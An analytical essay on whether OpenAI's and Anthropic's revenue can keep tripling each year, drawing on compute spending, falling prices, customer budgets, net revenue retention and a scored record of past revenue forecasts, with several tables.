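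Most of Anthropic's growth has probably come from customers it already had. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that a group of customers who spent $100 a year earlier was spending about $900 by September 2026, even after subtracting losses from those who left or cut back. This increase doesn't rule out diffusion, because a firm can spend nine times as much by giving the same tool to more of its staff.

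Anthropic's revenue growth after coding agents improved in late 2025 suggests that adoption follows capability gains with a delay. Patience reports that the company's run rate rose from $9 billion at the end of the year to $14 billion in February and $19 billion in March. It then more than doubled by May. Growth was fastest several months after the agents improved, as one would expect if firms needed time to try, approve and distribute them. Anthropic also announced a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that it was not broadly released, so few customers could have been paying for it during the steepest part of the rise. Revenue therefore depends on the models customers can buy, which may be less capable than the developer's best model.

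OpenAI's sales in autumn 2026 point more towards progress. Hindustan Times reports that they surged after the company launched GPT-6 in September, then stayed flat through November, largely because GPT-6.2 had a lacklustre debut. The run rate of $50 billion was nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook, which implies an outlook of about $62 billion. Diffusion alone should have kept sales rising, since most of the world's firms had barely started using GPT-6.

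The timing fits this account only loosely, though. OpenAI's run rate was about $30 billion at the start of July and passed $40 billion by mid-August, so about half of the third quarter's rise came before GPT-6. GPT-6.2 also can't explain the whole stall, because Zvi was still waiting for its release when he reviewed Anthropic's prospectus at the end of October.

### Prices, computing power and rivals

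Falling prices are the first reason revenue may not track capability. According to Morningstar figures cited by Hürriyet Daily News, the cost of processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in late 2026. A customer whose needs had not changed could now pay 1/34 as much. To maintain its revenue, a developer has to sell far more of the same work or offer work that cheaper models cannot do. Lower prices may also help explain why customers move to new models, which can be cheaper as well as better. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic says Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5. If competition forced prices down faster, a gain of 15 ECI points would increase revenue by much less than a factor of ten.

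The supply of computing power also affects sales. Anthropic says demand has consistently exceeded its capacity, so some of its revenue growth may reflect the arrival of chips it ordered a year or more earlier. Tom's Hardware calculates that the share of Anthropic's compute spending that went to serving paying customers fell from at most 44% in the first half of 2025 to at most 27% a year later. Revenue grew 14-fold over the same period, while spending on serving customers rose only 2.3-fold, so revenue per dollar of that spending rose sixfold, from $1.14 to $6.84. Better models probably contributed to this increase, because customers will pay more for them, but so did more efficient software and chips. The AI Futures Project's curve attributes the whole increase to ECI.

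Rivals matter because customers compare models, while ECI measures each model's ability on its own. If every developer's best model gained 15 points in a year, each would be more useful, but no developer would have a larger lead to charge for. Zvi attributed Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to OpenAI's impressive GPT-6 Astra and to customers' dislike of several Opus releases, and he expected a recovery after Opus 5.5. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) also suggests that demand for Claude Code and the company's other products may have been nearing saturation. Anthropic's run rate rose 14% in October, soon after it released Opus 5.5, which fits Zvi's explanation better. But OpenAI's sales were flat that autumn, so some of that rise may have been money that would otherwise have gone to ChatGPT.

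Fitting the two developers' combined revenue to ECI would remove the effect of customers moving between them. Their combined run rate has grown 4.3x a year since the start of 2024. If ECI rose 15 points a year over that period, combined revenue grew tenfold for every 24-point rise in ECI, compared with every 15-point rise in the AI Futures Project's fit.

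## Testing whether revenue can keep compounding

Most extrapolations from AI revenue to transformative AI require revenue to roughly triple each year into the early 2030s. At that pace, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate of $131 billion would grow 243-fold in five years. Their growth could slow well before then because of the difficulty of growing at large size, limits on customers' budgets and the supply of computing power, falling prices, or dependence on a few large buyers.

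### Growth at large size

Epoch AI searched in 2025 for companies that had more than doubled their revenue in one year from a base above $10 billion, and found three. Gilead Sciences went from $11 billion to $25 billion in 2014 with a new hepatitis C drug. Cheniere Energy went from $16 billion to $33 billion in 2022, when natural gas prices jumped. Nvidia more than doubled its revenue two years in a row, starting from about $28 billion. Revenue at Gilead and Cheniere levelled off and fell over the next two years. None of these doublings started above $100 billion, and none of the companies tripled its revenue in a year.

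The AI boom has since added to the list. Nvidia's annualized revenue doubled from $228 billion to $463 billion in the year to October 2026, so a company can double at that size. But Nvidia's growth depends on AI companies' spending, so it is not independent evidence that AI companies can grow that fast. OpenAI is on course for about $35 billion in revenue in 2026, up from roughly $13 billion.

Growth is usually much slower. Epoch AI found seven US companies that grew from $10 billion to $100 billion in revenue within a decade. They took seven to ten years, and their median growth was 1.3x a year. Five years at 1.3x would take the two developers to about $490 billion. That forecast is probably too low, because few of those companies were growing as fast as OpenAI or Anthropic when they passed $10 billion. Still, constant 3x growth would require the developers to triple their revenue five years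 in a row, and no company in the search had tripled its revenue in even one year.

### Customers' budgets

The table compares the combined run rate after each tripling with three budgets. The first two are rough assumptions: $1.4 trillion a year for the world's software spending, and $1.2 trillion for software engineers' pay (30 million engineers at an average of $40,000). The third is Erdil's $20 trillion estimate of pay for remote work.

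| Triplings from October 2026 | Combined run rate | Share of software spending | Share of engineers' pay | Share of pay for remote work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $131 billion | 9% | 11% | 0.7% |
| 1 | $393 billion | 28% | 33% | 2% |
| 2 | $1.2 trillion | 84% | 98% | 6% |
| 3 | $3.5 trillion | 253% | 295% | 18% |
| 4 | $10.6 trillion | 758% | 884% | 53% |
| 5 | $31.8 trillion | 2,274% | 2,653% | 159% |

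Companies could pay for one more tripling of AI revenue largely out of their existing spending on software and developers. A second tripling would absorb most of either budget, so by late 2028 a large part of the growth would have to come from other kinds of work. Revenue from software work could exceed either current budget, since firms may commission far more software when it costs less to make. But after a fifth tripling, AI revenue would exceed everything employers now pay for remote work.

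Epoch AI roughly estimated that AI might earn $220 billion a year in the near term. It assumed that remote-capable tasks make up about 20% of a $110 trillion world economy, that AI raises productivity in them by 10%, and that the developer keeps a tenth of the gain. The two developers' run rate is already 60% of that estimate. To earn $1.2 trillion while keeping a tenth of the gain, they would need to raise productivity by about 54% across all these tasks. A smaller increase would be enough if they kept a larger share of the gain, but competition makes it harder to keep more.

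### Computing power

A developer can earn more by buying more compute or by earning more from each dollar of it:

Revenue growth factor = growth in compute spending × growth in revenue per dollar of compute

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 12.3 times what it had been a year earlier. Its compute and infrastructure spending was $9.86 billion, 4.8 times the year-earlier amount, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026). Revenue per dollar of compute therefore rose about 2.5-fold.

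Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute has recently fallen. Hindustan Times (2026) reports that the company's compute costs dropped from 251% of sales in early 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026, then rose to 58% in the third. Each dollar of compute thus brought in $0.40, then $2.08, then $1.72. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it used $5.0 billion of capacity under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than multi-year ones. Anthropic expects to replace that capacity with cheaper dedicated infrastructure, so revenue per dollar of compute may recover.

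Contracts already signed could support another year of very fast growth. Anthropic has $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year to September 2027, compared with about $22 billion of compute spending in the previous 12 months. If all of that money bought compute for use that year, and each dollar spent on compute still brought in $1.72, revenue would be about $122 billion, or 3.4 times the previous year's. But some of the money will go to chips and buildings that won't serve customers until later.

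Over a longer period, the contracts fall far short of what Anthropic would need to triple its revenue every year. About $447.5 billion of the commitments falls before the end of 2030, according to Yicai, which leaves an average of roughly $116 billion a year after the first year. At $1.72 of revenue per dollar committed, that would support about $200 billion of annual revenue. If Anthropic's revenue tripled every year, it would reach about $2.9 trillion in the year to September 2030. The company can sign more contracts, and Zvi expects it to need them. But $213.8 billion of the existing commitments depends on conditions such as permits and suppliers' financing, and Anthropic warns that tighter credit could delay capacity or make it more expensive.

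The same problem appears when compute is measured in gigawatts of data-centre power. Epoch AI estimates that one gigawatt costs about $50 billion to build, or $10 billion a year spread over five years. Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter would therefore pay for roughly four gigawatts, each bringing in about $17 billion of revenue a year. At that rate, $31.8 trillion of revenue would require around 1,850 gigawatts, costing more than $90 trillion. If revenue per gigawatt rose by half every year, about 240 gigawatts, costing $12 trillion, would be enough. For comparison, the chip deals OpenAI had announced by late 2025 totalled 26 gigawatts over a decade.

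Raising the money could be difficult even for much smaller plans. OpenAI's operating loss rose to $10.9 billion in the third quarter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The company has more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough to cover losses of that size for about three years. But it has also signed up for around $750 billion of computing power by the end of the decade and recently cut the size of its funding round, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

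### Falling prices

OpenAI made a fivefold price cut in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Moonshot, a Chinese developer of open models, offers its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Opus 5.5.

When prices fall, sales volume has to grow faster than revenue. Morningstar's estimates imply that the price of work of a fixed quality falls nearly sevenfold each year. If customers bought only work of that quality, developers would have to sell about 20 times as much as the year before to triple their revenue each year.

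Customers have instead moved to better models. Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic lost about $600 million to lower prices, only 3.4% of what the same sales would have brought in at the old prices, while the price of fixed-quality work was falling by more than a third each quarter. The comparison is imperfect because the $600 million excludes revenue lost when customers switched to a cheaper Claude model, but it suggests that Anthropic has mostly avoided the general fall in prices by releasing better models.

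This makes revenue depend more on progress than diffusion alone would suggest. If the best closed models stopped improving, open ones could catch up within months, and competition would push prices towards the cost of running the models. Usage might keep growing while the developers' revenue stalled.

Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, argues that even a 90% price cut would not shrink total AI spending if usage keeps growing at its current pace. After such a cut, usage would have to grow tenfold to keep total spending level and 30-fold to triple it. Usage can also grow much faster than revenue. Hindustan Times reports that daily use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rose tenfold between early August and late October, while the company's annualized revenue rose only from about $40 billion to $50 billion.

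### Large customers and retention

Five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, roughly $8 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic depends less on its very largest customers than it did in 2025. Two customers each accounted for 12% of revenue that year, and none exceeded 10% in 2026, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026).

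Meta and Microsoft, which had spent billions on Anthropic's technology, have been pushing staff to use in-house tools, and companies of all kinds have started limiting how much AI their engineers use. In *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Axios warned in June that Anthropic was especially vulnerable to this resistance because it sells mainly to businesses. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could also give their own models better terms on the cloud services through which Anthropic makes nearly half its sales.

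If the five largest customers halved their spending, Anthropic would lose about an eighth of its revenue. It would make up the loss in about a month at the third quarter's growth rate, or in four months if it were growing only 1.5x a year. The loss would delay growth rather than cap it, unless other firms also cut their spending. Few companies have the researchers and chips to build their own tools, as Meta and Microsoft do, but any company can limit its engineers' spending.

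In favour of continued growth, existing customers are spending far more than they did a year ago. Net revenue retention measures this:

Net revenue retention = revenue now from customers of a year ago / what the same customers paid then

Anthropic's rate was about 900% in September 2026. In June, PitchBook had assumed 140%, with an upper bound of 170%. Anthropic's revenue over the past 12 months was about 13 times its revenue over the previous 12 months, so a 900% rate suggests that existing customers supplied about 9/13, or 69%, of the past 12 months' revenue.

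The measure makes a young company look better than it otherwise would because many customers were only experimenting a year earlier. Suppose a bank pays $10,000 to test Claude with one of its ten teams, then $90,000 a year later when nine teams use it. Its retention is 900%. If the tenth team joins the next year and each team still spends $10,000, retention falls to 111%, even though no team has cut back. The bank would then have no teams left to add, but it could still spend much more if each team found new uses for Claude.

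Anthropic also has fewer large firms left to win. Financial Express reports that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, already pay it at least $100,000 a year. Anthropic can win each remaining firm only once, so its growth must increasingly come from customers using Claude for more work. It has more room to grow in the wider Global 2000, where only about 30% of companies spend that much.

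### New markets

Adoption of a product often follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. Revenue can keep growing exponentially if a new S-curve begins before the last one flattens. You and Bye describe AI's growth this way and suggest that agents that can complete large projects or automate white-collar work beyond coding could start the next curve.

For total revenue to keep tripling every year, each wave must be much larger than the last. The ChatGPT and coding agent waves began about three years apart, and revenue that triples every year grows 27-fold in that time. If the first wave was roughly the size of AI developers' revenue at the end of 2025, $30 billion, coding agents would have to bring the total to about $800 billion, and the next wave would have to bring it to about $22 trillion. The coding wave could conceivably grow that large if engineers and their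 employers spent heavily. The next wave would need to reach most kinds of office work.

Faster AI research could make these jumps smaller by bringing the waves closer together. Rijo reports that Anthropic said in its filing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. According to Yicai, the definition requires AI to speed up progress until one year brings as much as two years did between 2018 and 2024. If that cut the gap between waves from three years to 18 months, each wave would have to multiply revenue by only about five. However, Anthropic has not found that any existing model meets the definition, and customers might not adopt new tools twice as fast just because they arrive sooner.

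Some signs suggest that AI sales are spreading beyond coding. In the third quarter, more than half of Anthropic's large customers used both its developer platform and at least one of its own applications, up from about 30% at the end of 2025, according to Financial Express. This is weak evidence because the application could be Claude Code. OpenAI has introduced a product for investment banks and a cheaper model for tasks such as processing invoices, and it is preparing models for cybersecurity. Separate revenue figures for these products would be better evidence than the launches.

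Advertising alone cannot keep revenue tripling. OpenAI has about 100 million paying users, 8.5% of its weekly users, and nearly 1.1 billion who do not pay. Its $3 billion of annualized advertising revenue is less than $3 for each nonpaying user. Even at $50 each per year, advertising would bring in about $54 billion, while tripling the two developers' combined run rate once would take another $262 billion.

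### Two explanations of the slowdown

The slowdown in late 2026 could be a temporary interruption or the start of a lasting decline in growth. Anthropic's growth slowed sharply in the third quarter while OpenAI's sped up, and in October the reverse happened. People who expect growth to continue can attribute this to competition between the two companies, since saturation would more likely have slowed both at once.

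A shortage of compute may also have held Anthropic back. It was willing to pay a premium for short-term capacity, which suggests it could not get enough on better terms. But because it uses most of its compute for research and training, the purchase does not show that it had unmet customer demand.

Those who expect growth to slow can point to the developers' combined revenue, whose growth fell from 75% in the second quarter to 48% in the third. The drop came just as customers began limiting use and Meta and Microsoft turned to their own tools. If the burst of growth from coding agents fades as the one after ChatGPT's launch did, 2026 was an unusually fast year.

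Even in the slower third quarter, combined revenue grew 48%, a pace of 4.8x a year, while constant 3x annual growth requires only 32% a quarter. Fourth-quarter growth will be closer to that rate. If OpenAI earns $12.5 billion and Anthropic's run rate keeps rising 14% a month, as it did in October, combined revenue will grow about 32%. If Anthropic's run rate instead stays at its October level, combined revenue will grow only about 20%, or 2.1x a year.

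### Constant and decaying growth

The table uses a simple model to show how much this difference matters, with three paths that start from the $131 billion run rate at the end of October 2026. The first triples every year. The second grows 3x, 2x and 1.5x, then 1.3x in each of the last two years, much like the path You and Bye describe for a maturing industry. The third skips the tripling and starts at 2x. Anthropic also assumed in its 2025 plan that growth would slow each year, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025).

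| End of October | Constant 3x | One more 3x year, then slower | Slower from now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $393 billion | $393 billion | $262 billion |
| 2028 | $1.2 trillion | $786 billion | $393 billion |
| 2029 | $3.5 trillion | $1.2 trillion | $511 billion |
| 2030 | $10.6 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $664 billion |
| 2031 | $31.8 trillion | $2.0 trillion | $863 billion |

After five years, constant 3x growth gives 16 times as much revenue as the middle path, although both reach $393 billion in the first year. The middle path's $2 trillion would still make AI one of the largest industries in history. If revenue on that path then grew 1.3x a year, it would reach $20 trillion around 2040, compared with 2031 under constant 3x growth.

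Another year of tripling would rule out the slowest path without showing that tripling will last. If growth on the middle path slowed smoothly, it would fall from about 37% in the first quarter to 27% in the fourth, compared with a steady 32% on the constant path. A popular model or a poor one can easily change a quarter's growth by more than that. The next four quarters can, however, separate constant 3x from a slowdown that has already begun:

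| Result for the third quarter of 2027 | Constant 3x | Slower from now |
|---|---|---|
| Combined quarterly revenue, up from $27 billion | about $81 billion | about $54 billion |
| Anthropic's net revenue retention, if existing customers still supply 69% of revenue | about 210% | about 140% |

If OpenAI and Anthropic slowed in the same quarter while both had spare compute, weak demand would explain the slowdown better than competition or a chip shortage. If growth sped up after cheaper capacity became available, that would suggest supply was short in 2026. Large sales outside coding would be the best sign that another S-curve had begun, especially if customers kept buying after their trials ended and open models had caught up with the version they first bought.

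## Checking how earlier revenue forecasts turned out

OpenAI, Anthropic and outside forecasters have been predicting AI revenue since 2022, and some of their predictions can now be compared with results. The size and direction of the errors give a rough idea of how much to trust current forecasts.

### Scoring a forecast

The simplest fair score divides the result by the forecast:

Score = actual revenue / forecast revenue

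A score of 1 means the forecast was exact, and a score of 2 means revenue was twice the forecast. The forecast and the actual figure must cover the same company and period. Both must be run rates or both must be recognized revenue, with partners' fees counted the same way.

OpenAI's forecasts of its 2025 revenue also became more accurate over time. Its actual revenue was $13.1 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. In September 2024 the company expected $11.6 billion, according to financial documents described in Isaac and Griffith (2024), *OpenAI projects its revenue to increase to $11.6 billion next year*. By March 2025 it expected $12.7 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Expects Revenue Will Triple to $12.7 Billion This Year* (2025), and by the autumn it expected about $13 billion. Actual revenue was 1.13, 1.03 and 1.01 times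 these forecasts, respectively.

OpenAI's result looks much better against a fourth number, a projection of $10 billion. CGTN's *OpenAI sees $600 billion in compute spending through 2030* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says OpenAI beat that projection, for a score of 1.3. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, gives the same target from the Financial Times. An unnamed source told Reuters about the $10 billion after the year had ended, while OpenAI was asking investors for more than $100 billion. A company can choose which of its old targets to mention, so a forecast made public before the result is better evidence.

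Revenue forecasts also need to be kept separate from forecasts of costs and profit, which are even easier to confuse. CGTN reports that OpenAI spent $8 billion in 2025, while Stan reports $34 billion. The $8 billion is the net cash that left the company, and the $34 billion is its total expenses.

Finally, a forecast for three years ahead is harder than one for next year. To compare them, a reader can convert the score into an error in annual growth:

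Error in annual growth = score^(1 / years ahead)

If revenue two years later is four times the forecast, it grew twice as fast each year as the forecaster expected.

### OpenAI's forecasts

OpenAI's first widely reported revenue forecast came out about two weeks after it launched ChatGPT. The company told investors it expected $200 million in revenue in 2023 (Techzine) and $1 billion by 2024 (Dastin, Hu and Dave, 2022, *ChatGPT owner OpenAI projects $1 billion in revenue by 2024*). It had taken in $28 million in 2022, so it was predicting sevenfold growth in 2023.

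The $200 million forecast for 2023 was still far too low, though the size of the error depends on which revenue figure is used. Techzine's *OpenAI reaches €1.45 billion annual revenue* compares it with $1.6 billion, which would give a score of 8. But $1.6 billion was almost certainly a run rate, not the year's total. Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI's monthly revenue was $300 million in August 2024, up 1,700% since the start of 2023, which implies about $17 million in January 2023. Monthly revenue had passed $80 million by August 2023, and a $1.6 billion run rate means $133 million in December. If revenue grew smoothly between those months, the total for 2023 was about $0.8 billion. Other press reports put it at about $1 billion, so the score is 4 or 5.

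OpenAI's revenue in 2024 was $3.7 billion, compared with a forecast of $1 billion. Its revenue grew nearly twice as fast each year as the company had expected.

Reuters' *OpenAI on track to generate more than $1 billion revenue* (August 2023) forecast revenue for the next 12 months at little more than the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, which assumes almost no growth. Monthly revenue rose from about $80 million to $300 million over that period, so the total was probably about $2.1 billion.

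The forecasts became much more accurate after that. Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Plans Aggressive Monthly Subscription Fee Increase* reports that OpenAI had aimed for $3.4 billion in revenue in 2024, which would score 1.09. But $3.4 billion was also its annualized revenue in the middle of that year, so the newspaper may have confused the two. OpenAI also met its target of a $20 billion run rate by the end of 2025. Its finance chief said the figure had topped $20 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

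OpenAI's record in 2026 is mixed. It missed an internal revenue target for the first quarter, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Chivers (2026), *OpenAI reportedly misses key internal revenue*, cites the same Journal report and attributes the miss partly to business lost to Anthropic and Google. City AM's *OpenAI fails to hit growth targets ahead of IPO* says the company also missed its annual revenue target, but this conflicts with every other account of 2025.

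The first-quarter miss turned out to be a poor predictor of the full year's revenue. OpenAI had forecast $30 billion for 2026. If its run rate stays at $50 billion through December, its revenue for the year will be about $35 billion, for a score of 1.16. Managers often set their staff deliberately hard targets, while a company that expects to raise money again has a reason to give investors forecasts it can beat.

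By September, OpenAI had raised its forecast for 2026 to $36 billion, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*. The company will probably fall slightly short of that because its sales stalled in the autumn. Hindustan Times reports that neither consumers nor businesses increased their spending as much as OpenAI had expected, which left the run rate nearly 20% below an internal outlook of about $62 billion.

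These two forecasts are consistent. A run rate rising steadily from $50 billion to $62 billion over the fourth quarter would bring in about $14 billion, enough to take the year's revenue just past $36 billion. If the run rate stayed at $50 billion, the quarter would bring in $12.5 billion. The run rate would then be almost 20% below forecast, but annual revenue only about 3% below. The run rate shortfall is the better warning about 2027, since that year would start from the lower level.

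### Anthropic's forecasts

Anthropic's forecasts for 2025 were close. Its most optimistic one from that summer was $4.7 billion, and the audited result was $4.59 billion. In October it expected a $9 billion run rate by the end of the year, which it reached.

Anthropic's forecasts for 2026 were too low by a factor of three or more. Reuters' *Anthropic aims to nearly triple annualized revenue in 2026, sources say* (2025) gives a base case of a $20 billion run rate at the end of 2026 and a best case of $26 billion. Anthropic's run rate had passed the best case by April. At the end of October it was $81 billion, four times the base case, with two months left in the year.

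In early 2026, the company raised its revenue forecast for the year by 20%, to as much as $18 billion, according to The Information, a technology news site. Its revenue in the first nine months was $33.24 billion. If its run rate stays at October's level, it will bring in about $54 billion in 2026, and if growth continues at October's pace, about $56 billion. Either total would roughly match the $55 billion it forecast for 2027.

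Anthropic's forecast of up to $70 billion in 2028 also looks too low. When The Information reported it in 2025, the company had just raised its most optimistic forecasts by 13% to 28%. If sales stayed at their October level, Anthropic would exceed $70 billion in 2027. It would miss the 2028 forecast only if sales fell by about 14% from that level.

In December 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought it perhaps most likely that Anthropic's revenue would pass OpenAI's within a year (quoted in Garfinkle 2026, *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*). OpenAI's run rate was then more than twice as high. Anthropic passed OpenAI well before the year was up, in the second quarter of 2026, with revenue of $11.56 billion against $6.7 billion. The lead is too large for partners' fees to explain, since Anthropic would still have had $9.6 billion after a 17% deduction. Yet Anthropic's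 own plan, made weeks after Amodei's prediction, forecast revenue of only $18 billion, well below OpenAI's $30 billion.

### Outside forecasters

FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company, published estimates of OpenAI's revenue to accompany *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario. Its simple model fitted an exponential curve to a few reported figures from 2023 and 2024, with growth of 9.4% a month, or 2.9x a year. The curve put 2025 revenue at $10.96 billion and the December run rate at $17.1 billion, both about a sixth below the actual figures.

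FutureSearch's table stops there, but extending its curve gives a run rate of $29 billion for June 2026 and $46 billion for November. OpenAI's run rate was about $30 billion at the start of July and $50 billion at the end of November. The curve, drawn in April 2025, was closer to the November figure than OpenAI's own outlook for that quarter.

This success depends on having chosen a quantity that happened to match the forecast. *AI 2027* is about whichever company leads the field, and by late 2026 that was Anthropic. Its October run rate was almost twice the $42 billion on the curve. A forecaster who used OpenAI's revenue to represent the whole frontier would have missed most of the growth in 2026.

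In October 2025, Epoch AI doubted that OpenAI would reach the $100 billion in revenue it projected for 2028. Revenue would have to grow 2.3x in 2026, 2x in 2027 and 1.6x in 2028, and Epoch found no company that had grown from about $10 billion to $100 billion in three years. OpenAI expected half of the 2028 total to come directly from ChatGPT, and Epoch calculated that this equaled 210 million subscriptions at $20 a month. ChatGPT had 20 million paying subscribers in April 2025 and has about 100 million now.

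Epoch's doubt can't be settled for another two years. OpenAI is ahead of schedule after growing about 2.7x in 2026, and now needs to grow 1.7x in each of the next two years. At its current rate of sales, it would bring in $50 billion in 2027 even without further growth, which Epoch described as an impressive result for 2028. Anthropic could break the historical pattern first. Its annual revenue first passed $10 billion in 2026, and would reach $100 billion in 2027 if it grew about 1.8x.

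Banks and research firms have tended to forecast the size of a "market", which makes their numbers harder to check. Bloomberg Intelligence (2023) predicted that the generative AI market would grow 42% a year, from $40 billion in 2022 to $1.3 trillion in 2032. At that rate, it would reach about $163 billion in 2026, close to Exponential View's estimate of a $175 billion annual pace. But Bloomberg Intelligence included computer hardware, and Nvidia alone now sells at a rate of $463 billion a year, so the forecast was far too low by its own definition. PitchBook's June 2026 assumption about spending by Anthropic's existing customers was also far too low.

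The main forecasts and their results are below. Results for 2026 assume that both companies' run rates stay at the latest reported level through December.

| Made | Forecast | Amount | Result | Score | Original source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | OpenAI, 2023 revenue | $0.2 billion | $0.8 billion to $1 billion | 4 to 5 | Reuters, through Techzine |
| December 2022 | OpenAI, 2024 revenue | $1 billion | $3.7 billion | 3.7 | Reuters, by Dastin and colleagues |
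| September 2024 | OpenAI, 2025 revenue | $11.6 billion | $13.1 billion | 1.13 | New York Times, by Isaac and Griffith |
| March 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 revenue | $12.7 billion | $13.1 billion | 1.03 | Bloomberg Law |
| March 2025 | OpenAI, 2026 revenue | $29.4 billion | about $35 billion | 1.19 | Bloomberg Law |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, run rate at end of 2025 | $17.1 billion | over $20 billion | 1.17 | FutureSearch |
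| Summer 2025 | Anthropic, 2025 revenue | up to $4.7 billion | $4.59 billion | 0.98 | The Decoder |
| October 2025 | Anthropic, run rate at end of 2026 | $20 billion to $26 billion | $81 billion in October | 3.1 to 4.1 | Reuters |
| Early 2026 | Anthropic, 2026 revenue | up to $18 billion | about $54 billion | 3.0 | The Information |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, 2026 revenue | $30 billion | about $35 billion | 1.16 | The Information, through The Decoder |
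| September 2026 | OpenAI, 2026 revenue | $36 billion | about $35 billion | 0.97 | Financial Times, through CNA |
| Autumn 2026 | OpenAI, run rate in fourth quarter | about $62 billion | $50 billion in November | 0.8 | Wall Street Journal, through Hindustan Times |
| 2025 | OpenAI, 2028 revenue | $100 billion | due in 2028 | | The Information, through Epoch AI |
| 2025 | Anthropic, 2028 revenue | up to $70 billion | due in 2028 | | The Information |
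| September 2026 | OpenAI, 2030 revenue | $350 billion | due in 2030 | | Financial Times, through CNA |

### The sceptics' record

Well-known sceptics mostly made claims about profit, productivity or survival, so fast revenue growth refutes fewer of them than their critics suppose.

In *AI's $600B Question* (2024), David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital calculated how much revenue the AI industry would need to justify its investment. He doubled Nvidia's annual sales of data-centre chips to cover the cost of the rest of the data centre, then doubled the total to give the companies using the chips a 50% margin. He did not predict that revenue would fall short of this amount. Applied to Nvidia's present sales, the same formula gives about $1.85 trillion, more than ten times Exponential View's estimate of what the industry earns. Although revenue has grown very fast since he wrote,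 the gap between required and actual revenue has widened.

In a June 2024 Goldman Sachs report, *Gen AI: Too Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?*, the economist Daron Acemoglu predicted that AI would raise US productivity by only about 0.5% in total over ten years. The forecast runs to 2034, and AI companies' sales cannot show whether it is right.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, came closer to a claim about revenue in *What if Generative AI Turned Out to Be a Dud?* (2023). He noted that generative AI was reportedly earning hundreds of millions of dollars a year and called thousandfold growth possible but highly speculative. If the starting figure was $500 million, revenue had grown about 350-fold by June 2026. Marcus had not ruled this out, but a reader who expected modest sales because of his essay would have been badly wrong.

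The technology writer Ed Zitron argued in *How Does OpenAI Survive?* (2024) that OpenAI could last more than two years only if, among other things, it raised more money than any start-up in history. OpenAI has lasted, partly by closing a $122 billion funding round, which Stan describes as the largest private one on record. Zitron was right about how much money the company would need, but too pessimistic if he doubted that investors would supply it.

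None of the four gave a figure for AI revenue that could go in the table, so they can't be scored as accurate or inaccurate. The same should apply to proponents who say only that AI revenue will "soon" transform the economy.

### Which way the errors run

Almost all the large errors were underestimates. The worst underestimate was off by a factor of four or five, while the worst overestimate was 25% too high. But the large errors came from two surprises, the popularity of ChatGPT in 2023 and of coding agents in 2026, so the table's 12 scored rows amount to far fewer independent tests. Between those surprises, the developers predicted their revenue to within about 20%.

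We would expect this pattern if companies can predict how an existing product will spread but not when a new one will take off. It doesn't justify tripling every company forecast. Tripling OpenAI's 2024 and 2025 forecasts would have been badly wrong.

Extrapolating revenue from the middle of a boom can also produce forecasts that are too high, because it overestimates how long the boom will last. Anyone who expected OpenAI to keep growing at its 2023 pace would have made this mistake. Developers have usually erred in the other direction, by underestimating growth at the start of a boom.

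Survivorship bias also distorts the record. Journalists report the revenue forecasts of OpenAI and Anthropic because those companies grew. Many start-ups with $28 million in sales have promised investors a sevenfold increase and failed, and few people remember their forecasts. A fair sample would follow every AI developer that made a forecast in 2022, including those that later shrank or were sold.

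Reaching one revenue milestone quickly also does not guarantee that a company will reach the next. Epoch looked for US companies that grew from under $1 billion in revenue to over $10 billion within three years and found four besides OpenAI: Moderna, Cheniere Energy, Uber and Google. Google later reached $100 billion, but the other three have not passed $40 billion.

Adding the two developers together removes part of this bias, because a customer who switches from one to the other does not change the total. At the start of 2026, OpenAI forecast $30 billion for the year and Anthropic up to $18 billion, for a total of up to $48 billion. They are on course for about $89 billion, or 1.9 times the forecast. Their forecasts implied that combined revenue would grow 2.7x, and it is on course to grow about 5x. This is probably the most useful result for the argument about timelines, because it covers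 the whole frontier and both forecasts were made in advance.

Forecasts of cash flow have been wrong in the other direction. In early 2025, OpenAI projected a total cash surplus of $14 billion for 2026 to 2030. By the third quarter of that year, the projection had become a deficit of $69 billion, and by early 2026 a deficit of $179 billion. CNA reports a deficit of $278 billion in the latest version. Across the last three versions, the company's revenue forecast for 2030 rose from $200 billion to more than $280 billion and then to $350 billion. Someone who trusted OpenAI's earlier projections would have underestimated both its sales and the cost of producing them. Higher revenue forecasts are therefore weaker evidence that the company can pay for further progress from its own earnings.

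### Today's forecasts

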